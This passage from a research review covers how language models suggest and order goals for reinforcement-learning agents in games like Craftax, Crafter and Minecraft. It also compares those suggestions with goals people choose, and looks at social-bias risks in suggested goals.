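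Learning progress estimates only G(m), using past gains that may not continue. Choosing the goal with the largest G(m) is the best policy if all goals matter equally, practice on one goal doesn't affect the others, and practice now doesn't change how much the agent can learn later. The last two conditions rarely hold when one network learns every goal.

The problem is clearest when only one goal matters. If that goal is to have 64 pieces of wood, w is zero for every other goal, so getting better at collecting 32 pieces has no value in the first term. All of its value is in the other two terms, which ordinary learning progress leaves out. Measuring those terms directly would take a great deal of extra training, so Pappalardo and colleagues use a language model to estimate them.

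### Two graphs drawn before training

The experiments use Craftax and 256 text goals, from "Have at least 1 wood" to defeating monsters several floors underground. Before the policy is trained, Gemini 3.7 Flash receives a long description of the game, including its recipes, and a description of the learner. The prompt specifies that the policy starts with no knowledge of Craftax, so Gemini has to judge what would be difficult for an untrained network. Gemini then supplies the links for two graphs.

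The first graph records which goals help with other goals. Gemini evaluates every ordered pair of goals, 65,280 in all, and adds a link from s to t if learning s should improve performance on t or make later practice on t more productive. Pappalardo and colleagues run this process five times with the goals in different orders, and the weight of each link is the share of runs that include it.

A goal's downstream potential, D, measures how much it should help with goals the agent has not yet mastered. For each such goal, the system finds the strongest path of one or two links, multiplies the weights along the path, and multiplies the result by 0.3 for each link. It then weights these values by importance and adds them up. Suppose only 64 wood matters and the graph contains these links:

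| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| 32 wood → 64 wood | 1.0 |
| 16 wood → 64 wood | 0.4 |
| 16 wood → 32 wood | 1.0 |

The potential of 32 wood is 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. For 16 wood, the direct path gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the path through 32 wood gives 0.3² × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.09, so its potential is the larger value, 0.12. Once the agent's success rate on a goal reaches 90%, the goal is considered mastered and links leading to it no longer count.

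The second graph covers goals that the agent has never achieved. For each goal, Gemini either judges that an untrained agent can start on it directly or names one to three other goals that the agent should be able to achieve first. The feasibility of a goal is the weighted average of the agent's current success rates on those goals. For example, suppose the goal is 64 wood, and the goals to achieve first are 32 wood, with a weight of 0.9, and 16 wood, with a weight of 0.1. If the agent succeeds at them 40% and 70% of the time, the feasibility of 64 wood is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.43. A goal that Gemini always judges feasible from the start has a feasibility of 1.

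The two graphs take about 480 queries for each type of learner, and the system doesn't use Gemini again during training. It keeps updating the agent's success rates and combines them with the graphs in two scores:

progress score = √|learning progress| × (importance + downstream potential)

feasibility score = feasibility × (importance + downstream potential), for goals with a success rate of 5% or less

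The system rescales importance and potential to make them comparable, then adds them. It picks 80% of the practice goals in proportion to the progress score, 10% in proportion to the feasibility score and 10% at random. As in OMNI, it estimates the learner's ability from measured success rates. It then uses relationships between goals, supplied by Gemini, to infer what those rates imply for other goals.

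### Results for one target goal

Pappalardo and colleagues first trained agents for a single target, with the other 255 goals available for practice. The table shows average success on the target after about 1.5 billion steps, over five runs:

| Target | Learning progress only | With both graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon (the first floor underground) | 2% | 44% |
| Have at least 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
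| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |
| Defeat a skeleton | Similar to the full method | 67% |

For the skeleton, the graphs sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Agents that practised only the target ended with a success rate of zero on all four. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points for the Dungeon.

Most of the benefit came from the first graph, and no method without it succeeded at the wood or furnace targets. The feasibility graph usually led to earlier improvement, but it delayed progress on the furnace and didn't consistently raise final success.

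In the best run on the wood target, the full method first gave much of the practice to smaller amounts of wood, while the agent's success rate at the target amount of 64 was still zero. As the agent became reliable at the smaller amounts, the method shifted practice to the target. A person might have chosen the same order, but the method derived it from the graph and the agent's success rates.

The learning-progress baseline was at a disadvantage in this comparison. All the importance was on the target, so progress on other goals was given no weight and the baseline could not favour useful practice. Pappalardo and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving half of the importance to the other 255 goals. The baseline then learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still more slowly than the full method. It got worse at reaching the Dungeon and still failed at the other two targets, so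 the disadvantage doesn't explain the main result.

They also shuffled the first graph's goal labels to check whether its content mattered. The shuffled graph kept some of the benefit. In the successful runs for the Dungeon and the furnace, however, the shuffled labels happened to give high potential to a real prerequisite, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe for the furnace, so the result may not mean that any graph would help.

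The choice of targets may make the method look more widely useful than it is. Pappalardo and colleagues ran a pilot on six targets and dropped two, seeing an orc soldier and obtaining a stone sword, because no method had any success on them at the end. They then included the pilot runs in the final results. The gains therefore apply to targets that at least one method could learn in the available time.

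### Results for all 256 goals

The graphs helped less when every goal had equal importance. An agent that used only the game's basic actions learned somewhat faster with the graphs than with learning progress alone, but it ended at about the same average success rate, around 13%. It also learned mostly the same goals with either method. Both methods did better than choosing goals at random or practising goals of intermediate difficulty (success rates between 10% and 90%).

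The benefit was larger for a second type of learner, which could reuse its own skills directly. While pursuing one goal, this agent could switch to another for 32 steps and then return, as long as it achieved that other goal at least a third of the time. With the graphs, its average success rate was 31.3%, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone, and it had some success on 41.3% of the goals instead of 31.6%.

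This fits the theory, since knowing which goals help with others is more useful when the agent has a good way to reuse what it learns. It also means that a curriculum that works well for one learner may do little for another, even in the same game with the same goals. Voyager reuses its skills as programs, so it might also benefit from such a graph, but nobody has tested that here.

Gemini's prompt included the rules of Craftax, so the experiments test whether it can work out a useful order from a good description of the game. Without such a description, the links would depend on Gemini's prior knowledge, and errors like the missing wooden pickaxe in ELLM could recur. The graphs leave out harmful effects, such as practice on one goal causing the agent to forget another. They also never change during training, so the agent's later experience can't add a link that Gemini left out.

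## Whose priorities the learned skills follow

An agent can practise suggested goals in a good order and master them even if nobody has asked people whether the goals are worth reaching. Four things can influence which skills it ends up with: what people want, what the language model finds plausible, what the prompt's author wrote and what the completion check can detect. "Craft an iron pickaxe" fits all four, so its presence among an agent's skills is no evidence for any one of them. Researchers can separate the influences only where they favour different goals, or by changing one and keeping the rest fixed:

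| Influence | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | People's choices of where objects belong in Housekeep | Compare the goals with those that people choose in the same environment |
| What the language model finds plausible | Codex suggests building a house in Crafter, which has no houses | Change the model and keep the prompt |
| What the prompt's author wrote | Voyager's prompt forbids digging a shelter | Change the prompt and keep the model |
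| What the completion check can detect | Voyager avoids building because its critic can't see | Change the check and keep the prompt and model |

Few experiments isolate the effect of a single change this well. Smyth and Suglia, for example, got Voyager to build after changing the model, the prompt and the critic's evidence.

### The argument for using a model in place of people

Du and colleagues call the goals ELLM gets from a language model "human-meaningful". OMNI relies on a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Colas and colleagues use ChatGPT in LMA3 because current algorithms need too many attempts for a person to take part in real time.

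The argument for using language models to suggest goals is that people write about what they do and care about, so a model that predicts their writing will assign higher probability to the goals they care about. This works well for ruling out goals that almost nobody has. ELLM unlocked about twice as many Crafter achievements as agents that sought novelty, partly because it spent less time on goals such as drinking trees.

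The argument is weaker for choosing among sensible goals. People don't write about activities in proportion to how often they do them or how much they value them. For example, they rarely mention sitting down to rest. A model's suggestions also depend on the prompt, whose wording may matter more than anything in the training text.

### Agreement with people's placements in Housekeep

Housekeep's correct placements come from people, so they allow a direct test of whether the language model agrees with human judgment. The model accepted 50% to 87.5% of the correct placements, depending on the task, and rejected 87.6% to 94.0% of the incorrect ones.

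The second range makes the model look better than it is, because most places in a house are wrong for any given object. If 8 of a task's 100 possible placements were correct, a model with the second task's rates would accept 7 of them and about 9 of the 92 incorrect ones. More than half of the robot's goals would then go against people's choices.

Some of the model's disagreements with the benchmark may not be mistakes. The model accepted putting a vase on the living-room table, a placement the benchmark labels incorrect, and rejected putting a pan in the living-room cabinet, a placement it labels correct. Du and colleagues consider both answers reasonable and suspect that people disagreed about these placements too. Because there are so few correct placements, such cases have a large effect on the score. The 85.7% in the first task would be six out of seven, and one more rejection like that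 of the pan would lower it to 71.4%.

To assess the model fairly, we would need to know how often one person agrees with the crowd. If that figure were also about 85%, the model would do as well as a person in the first two tasks. But it would still be predicting a consensus, and a robot tidies a particular home, so people whose habits differ, such as those who keep their pans in the living room, would have to tell the robot.

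### LMA3's 69 goals and 9,000 others

Colas and colleagues wrote LMA3's 69 test goals, which the agents never received, to find out whether it learns skills that people care about. They produced the list mostly by combining each type of action with each suitable object, as in "open the fridge", and added the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. Searching each agent's stored actions with a perfect relabeller gave these results for different versions of the system:

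| Version | Success on the 69 goals |
|---|---|
| Full LMA3 | 98% |
| With simple examples in the relabeller's prompt | 99% |
| With simple examples and no goal generator | 98% |
| With simple examples and no step-by-step reasoning | 96% |
| Agent trained directly on the 69 goals | 100% |

The agents covered nearly everything on the list. But they did equally well without the part of LMA3 that invents new goals, so the test provides no evidence that the goals ChatGPT invents match what people want. Colas and colleagues describe the test as a minimal requirement.

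The list also gives every goal equal weight. "Go to the kitchen", where the agent starts, counts as much as preparing and eating the meal in the cookbook, so an agent that fails only at the meal still scores 98.6%. A person in that kitchen would probably care most about the meal, but only two of the five full LMA3 agents had managed it, even after the search.

The 69 test goals amount to less than 1% of the roughly 9,000 differently worded goals each agent recorded. Many of the 9,000 are probably rewordings of one another, but others are new, such as "waste food" and putting an ingredient on a dining chair instead of the counter. Colas and colleagues did not ask people which of these goals were worth learning, though they suggest that judging relevance may require people to test the agents interactively.

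The eleven elaborate examples in the relabeller's prompt show the influence of the prompt's writer more clearly. They made the agents' goals more varied and complex, and led to slightly more goals with general words such as "ingredient" instead of an object's name. A larger share of each agent's goals were also unique to that agent. The examples, which Colas and colleagues call human advice, reflect the researchers' own preference for abstract and creative goals. The score on the 69 goals hardly changed, so the test could not detect this change in what the agents learned.

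The goal generator's proposals were much narrower. Its complex goals all involved preparing a recipe, with variations such as making it colourful or vegetarian. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the environment, a small kitchen full of ingredients. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the same kitchen the relabeller described tidying a knife into a drawer and packing apples into the dishwasher. The prompt's worked examples are unlikely to be the cause, since they involve washing dishes and lighting a fire. ChatGPT may have treated cooking as the purpose of a kitchen. Another possible cause is that the generator had to build each goal from ones the agent had already reached, many of which would have involved food.

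In other systems too, goals written by researchers are a weak measure of human priorities. Hafner chose Crafter's 22 achievements, and Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks that count as interesting in their tests of OMNI. Researchers tend to pick goals that a program can check, and often write the prompt as well as the test. The examples in ELLM's prompt closely matched the achievements used to measure exploration. Goals from researchers and language models may also follow the same conventions of survival games, so they could match without reflecting what most players want. Better evidence would come from people who know nothing about the system and choose goals freely in the same environment.

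### What people do without a set task

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) collected this kind of evidence for Crafter in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. They analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over, who each had up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the controls but gave no objective, and the game showed no score. They also trained some agents to seek novelty or variety and others to unlock achievements.

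Adults scored higher than the novelty and variety agents on every measure of exploration, and the agents needed over 100 times as many steps to reach similar scores. Since the players had never seen the list of achievements, this suggests that the list includes many things people do without being told to. However, more than half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had played Minecraft, so they may have been following its conventions. The achievement scores also don't measure anything else the players did.

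Some players seemed to explore broadly, and others to build on what they had already made. Players who unlocked more achievements also tended to experience a wider variety of situations and to have more control over what happened next (called empowerment). These are correlations, so they don't establish what the players were trying to do.

The players' speech is more direct evidence of their goals. Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what players said to themselves and used a language model to pick out the goals, which made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'. Many, such as "I need meat!", would fit easily into ELLM's list. One player, however, wanted to find out what happens when you die. Walking into lava would have served that goal, though Du and colleagues use it as an example of a goal that people are unlikely to care about.

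Lidayan and colleagues did not test an agent with suggested goals. They have published their recordings, so other researchers could compare a model's suggestions for a scene with what people did next.

People's goals become more varied when they can make up the rules. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated bedroom full of toys, and collected 98 of them. The games followed common sense, with people throwing balls and stacking blocks but never stacking balls. The researchers translated the games into programs and counted 126 kinds of component, such as the player holding an object. The five most common kinds made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the kinds appeared only once.

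A model that favours likely goals may reproduce common games and miss rare ones. Davidson and colleagues built a generator that searches for programs resembling games invented by people. Raters could not tell its games from real ones when people had also invented games of that kind. They rated its other games 1.4 points less human-like on a five-point scale and about one point less fun to play. The games that the generator scored as most human-like also tended to get lower creativity ratings. The generator is not a language model, so these results only suggest what might happen with one.

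### Tasks that people choose and tasks that they enjoy reading

In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) directly compared people's ideas with a language model's. They gave 176 people a list of objects in a living room and asked them to invent tasks to pass the time. They gave GPT-4o the same instructions in two versions, one of which added a particular participant's values and thinking style.

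| Kind of task | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| Tasks for several players, when another person was in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

GPT-4o favoured mental and artistic activities, which made up 74% of its tasks when it had a profile. Independent raters also judged its tasks more mentally demanding and less physically demanding than people's. Lu and colleagues found links between people's values and the tasks they invented. For example, people who were open to change tended to invent more novel tasks. GPT-4o did not reproduce these links, even when it had a profile.

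Yet the raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun. Researchers who relied on such ratings might therefore conclude that GPT-4o understands human interests very well, but they would conclude the opposite if they observed what people choose to do. People can like the idea of composing a tune and still choose to tidy up instead. This difference matters for systems like OMNI, where the model judges whether a task is interesting.

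Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training on human ratings contributes to the difference, because it rewards answers that seem engaging and discourages suggestions such as resting or cleaning. They didn't test this explanation, and they studied only one model. The participants only described their tasks, so the study doesn't show what they would have done in a real room.

Human data can also reflect a researcher's priorities, because instructions influence people's goals as well as a model's. Davidson and colleagues required single-player games, which excluded social activities. In Lu and colleagues' study, social activities made up more than half of people's tasks in rooms with another person.

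### Choosing goals in an alchemy game

The comparisons so far cover the content of goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines how people and models choose among the same goals over time. In its game, each of six potions requires two or four ingredients in the right order. The player chooses a potion, tries a recipe and learns whether it worked. After 144 such choices, the player takes a surprise test on all the potions. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments.

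One of their measures is the entropy of a player's choices,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of choices that went to potion i. An even spread over six potions gives 1.79. A player who chose one potion 80% of the time and the others 4% each would score 0.82. People averaged 1.67, so they spread their effort widely, even though nobody rewarded them for learning more than one recipe.

Most of the models spread their choices less widely. GPT-5 and Qwen3 often found one recipe that worked and kept repeating it. During the free-choice phase, they brewed the right potion more often than people did, but they did worse on the surprise test. A high success rate on self-chosen goals can therefore mean that the goals were too easy. ELLM's agents behaved similarly without the once-per-episode filter, but the reward was the cause.

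Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. It chose easy potions and repeated its previous choice about as often as they did, and it learned nearly all the recipes. But its runs were much more alike than people were, and Molinaro and colleagues found little variety between runs of the same model in general. On a combined measure of behaviour, all five models were further from the nearest person than people were from each other.

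This sameness could matter if one model sets goals for many agents. A thousand runs of one model might produce only slight variations on a single curriculum, with less variety than the goals a thousand people would choose. Asking the model to play a role may not help much. When Molinaro and colleagues told GPT-5 and Gemini to act as the university students in the original experiment, the effects were small and inconsistent.

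The main results also held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played on the same screen as the people. But the game has only six goals, and the models were choosing for themselves. OMNI measures the learner's progress separately, which leaves the language model a narrower job, and it would soon stop practising a recipe the learner had mastered. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against letting a model choose goals unaided than against OMNI's combined method.

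Models can also explore better than people without choosing as people do. In *Little Alchemy 2*, players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave four models 500 attempts each and compared them with records from 29,493 human players:

| Player | Elements discovered in 500 attempts |
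|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1, an OpenAI reasoning model | 177 |

Pan and colleagues explain the differences partly through empowerment, which in this game means how many further discoveries an element makes possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one, so a player who wants to keep discovering things should try to make a human first. People's choices reflected this, while the Llama models and GPT-4o mostly chose elements they had rarely used. o1's choices followed empowerment even more closely than people's did.

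The instructions told every player to discover new elements, so the counts show how well each player pursued that aim, but not whether the player would have chosen it. A goal setter as capable as o1 might lead an agent through a game much faster than a person would and still neglect things that people play the game for.

### Worlds that defy common sense

Another way to isolate a model's prior is to put the model in a world where that prior is wrong. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) creates such worlds by changing Crafter's rules. Trees may grow near sand, lava may be harmless and cows may attack. In one example, mining stone produces diamonds, and making a table requires two diamonds. Constraints on the changes keep every achievement possible and ensure that anything that lowers the player's health has a counterpart that restores it.

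Tang and colleagues tested agents in seven altered versions of Crafter. Their language-model agents used GPT-4, and one had a skill library modelled partly on Voyager's. All the agents did worse than in ordinary Crafter, even reinforcement-learning agents that had trained from scratch in each world and so had no common sense to mislead them. The altered worlds must therefore be harder in themselves, and false expectations can explain only part of the decline.

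Experience can correct those expectations. Tang and colleagues improved their agent's performance by having GPT-4 infer rules from what had happened after each subgoal and store them for later use. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have a language model predict whether each action will succeed, then compare the predictions with the results. The model infers rules from the agent's experience and writes them as short programs. One such rule is that making something fails unless a table is nearby. The system keeps a small set of rules that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible, and the agent checks its plans against them before acting. In Mars, it beat the success rates of earlier methods by 16.1% to 51.6%. XENON's success with altered Minecraft recipes also suggests that experience can correct such expectations.

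All of these corrections concern how the world works. An agent that attacks a hostile cow soon learns that it loses health, but it can't learn from the game that people would rather leave the cow alone. Mars keeps Crafter's achievements and gives them to the agents as goals, so it tests whether a model can revise its beliefs about how to reach a goal, not whether it can revise its view of which goals matter.

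A similar test for priorities would change the people instead of the rules. A researcher could let the model observe a household that keeps its pans in the living room for a while, then measure whether the model's suggestions begin to follow the household's habits. If the suggestions didn't, the model's prior would be overriding the evidence about what these people want.

### Ways for people to steer

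People can influence almost every part of the loop, and what they control depends on where they intervene. Voyager built its house and portal with a person replacing the critic or the curriculum. A human critic can judge things an inventory doesn't show, such as whether a house looks right. But the person had to be available throughout, and the demonstration doesn't show whether the agent would afterwards choose projects the person liked.

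A written list of tasks, like the one in SIMA 2's first self-improvement experiment, takes less of people's time. Its writers decide exactly what the agent practises, but the agent can't go beyond what they thought of. Suggested goals should remove this limitation. The list also becomes outdated as the agent improves.

People can also influence how the system judges attempts. For SIMA 2, people compared two attempts at the same task, and their preferences informed the scoring rubric. Those preferences help define what doing the task well means, but they don't show whether it was worth doing.

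Giving evaluation results to the task setter, as the SIMA Team can do, makes the curriculum more responsive to the agent's performance, but not necessarily to people's priorities. If the agent is bad at a task nobody wants done, low scores will lead to more practice at it. To avoid this, people would have to choose the evaluation tasks or rate their importance. Pappalardo and colleagues' method could readily use such ratings because it gives each goal an explicit weight, although they set the weights themselves.

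Putting examples in a prompt is the easiest way to steer a model's goals, and the effect of LMA3's eleven examples lasted over thousands of episodes. Descriptions of people seem less effective, judging by GPT-4o's response to personal profiles and the weak effects of role-playing in the potion game. Examples may work better because they show the desired kind of goal directly, whereas the model has to infer from a profile which goals such a person would have.

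Molinaro and colleagues suggest training models on interviews about how people choose their goals. They also point out that matching people is not always desirable. A model that copies people will miss the useful skills they tend to overlook. The designer has to decide whether the agent should do what people usually do or what they would want on reflection, and records of play help only with the first.

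### Social bias in suggested goals

An agent that follows people's habits too closely can also reproduce their prejudices. Du and colleagues warn that language models are prone to harmful social biases and stereotypes, and that an agent rewarded for following a model's suggestions could learn behaviour that reflects them. They worked only in simulation and did not measure such bias in ELLM's goals. They call for more careful study before anyone uses a system like ELLM in the real world.

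Suppose a robot learns to tidy a house where a boy and a girl have separate bedrooms, and it queries a language model about whether each toy belongs in each room. If the model's output is yes for the toy tools only in the boy's room and for the doll only in the girl's, ELLM will reward the robot for sorting the toys by stereotype. The policy keeps this habit after pretraining, when the language model is no longer used. The habit would also be hard to find by inspection because it is spread over the weights of a network. In a system like Voyager, people could at least read the list of tasks and the saved programs.

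One of the three remedies Du and colleagues propose is to filter harmful suggestions before they become goals. This would stop a goal that is objectionable in itself, but "put the doll in the girl's room" is harmless on its own. The bias lies in the pattern across many goals, which a filter that examines one goal at a time can't detect. Filters can also miss goals that are harmful only to some people, unless they take into account who the goal is for. Molinaro and colleagues cite a chatbot for people with eating disorders that suggested weight-loss goals, which might be unremarkable advice for someone else.

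Another remedy is to put guidelines in the prompt, but this works only if the model follows them. In their second Crafter prompt, Du and colleagues told Codex not to suggest undesirable actions, yet about a fifth of its suggestions still went against common sense. Newer models follow instructions better than Codex did, but someone still has to anticipate the problem and describe it, which is harder for a subtle stereotype than for a suggestion to eat a skeleton.

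The remaining proposal is to ask only closed questions about a restricted set of goals. The model then can't introduce a goal that the designers left out, but its answers still determine which listed goals are accepted. In the two-bedroom example, the approved list could include every combination of toy and room, and the robot would still learn the stereotype from the model's yes and no answers. Designers could check for the stereotype by swapping the words "boy" and "girl" in each question and seeing whether the answers change. They would also have to decide who draws up the list, since a goal that matters to a family but not to the designers may never appear on it.
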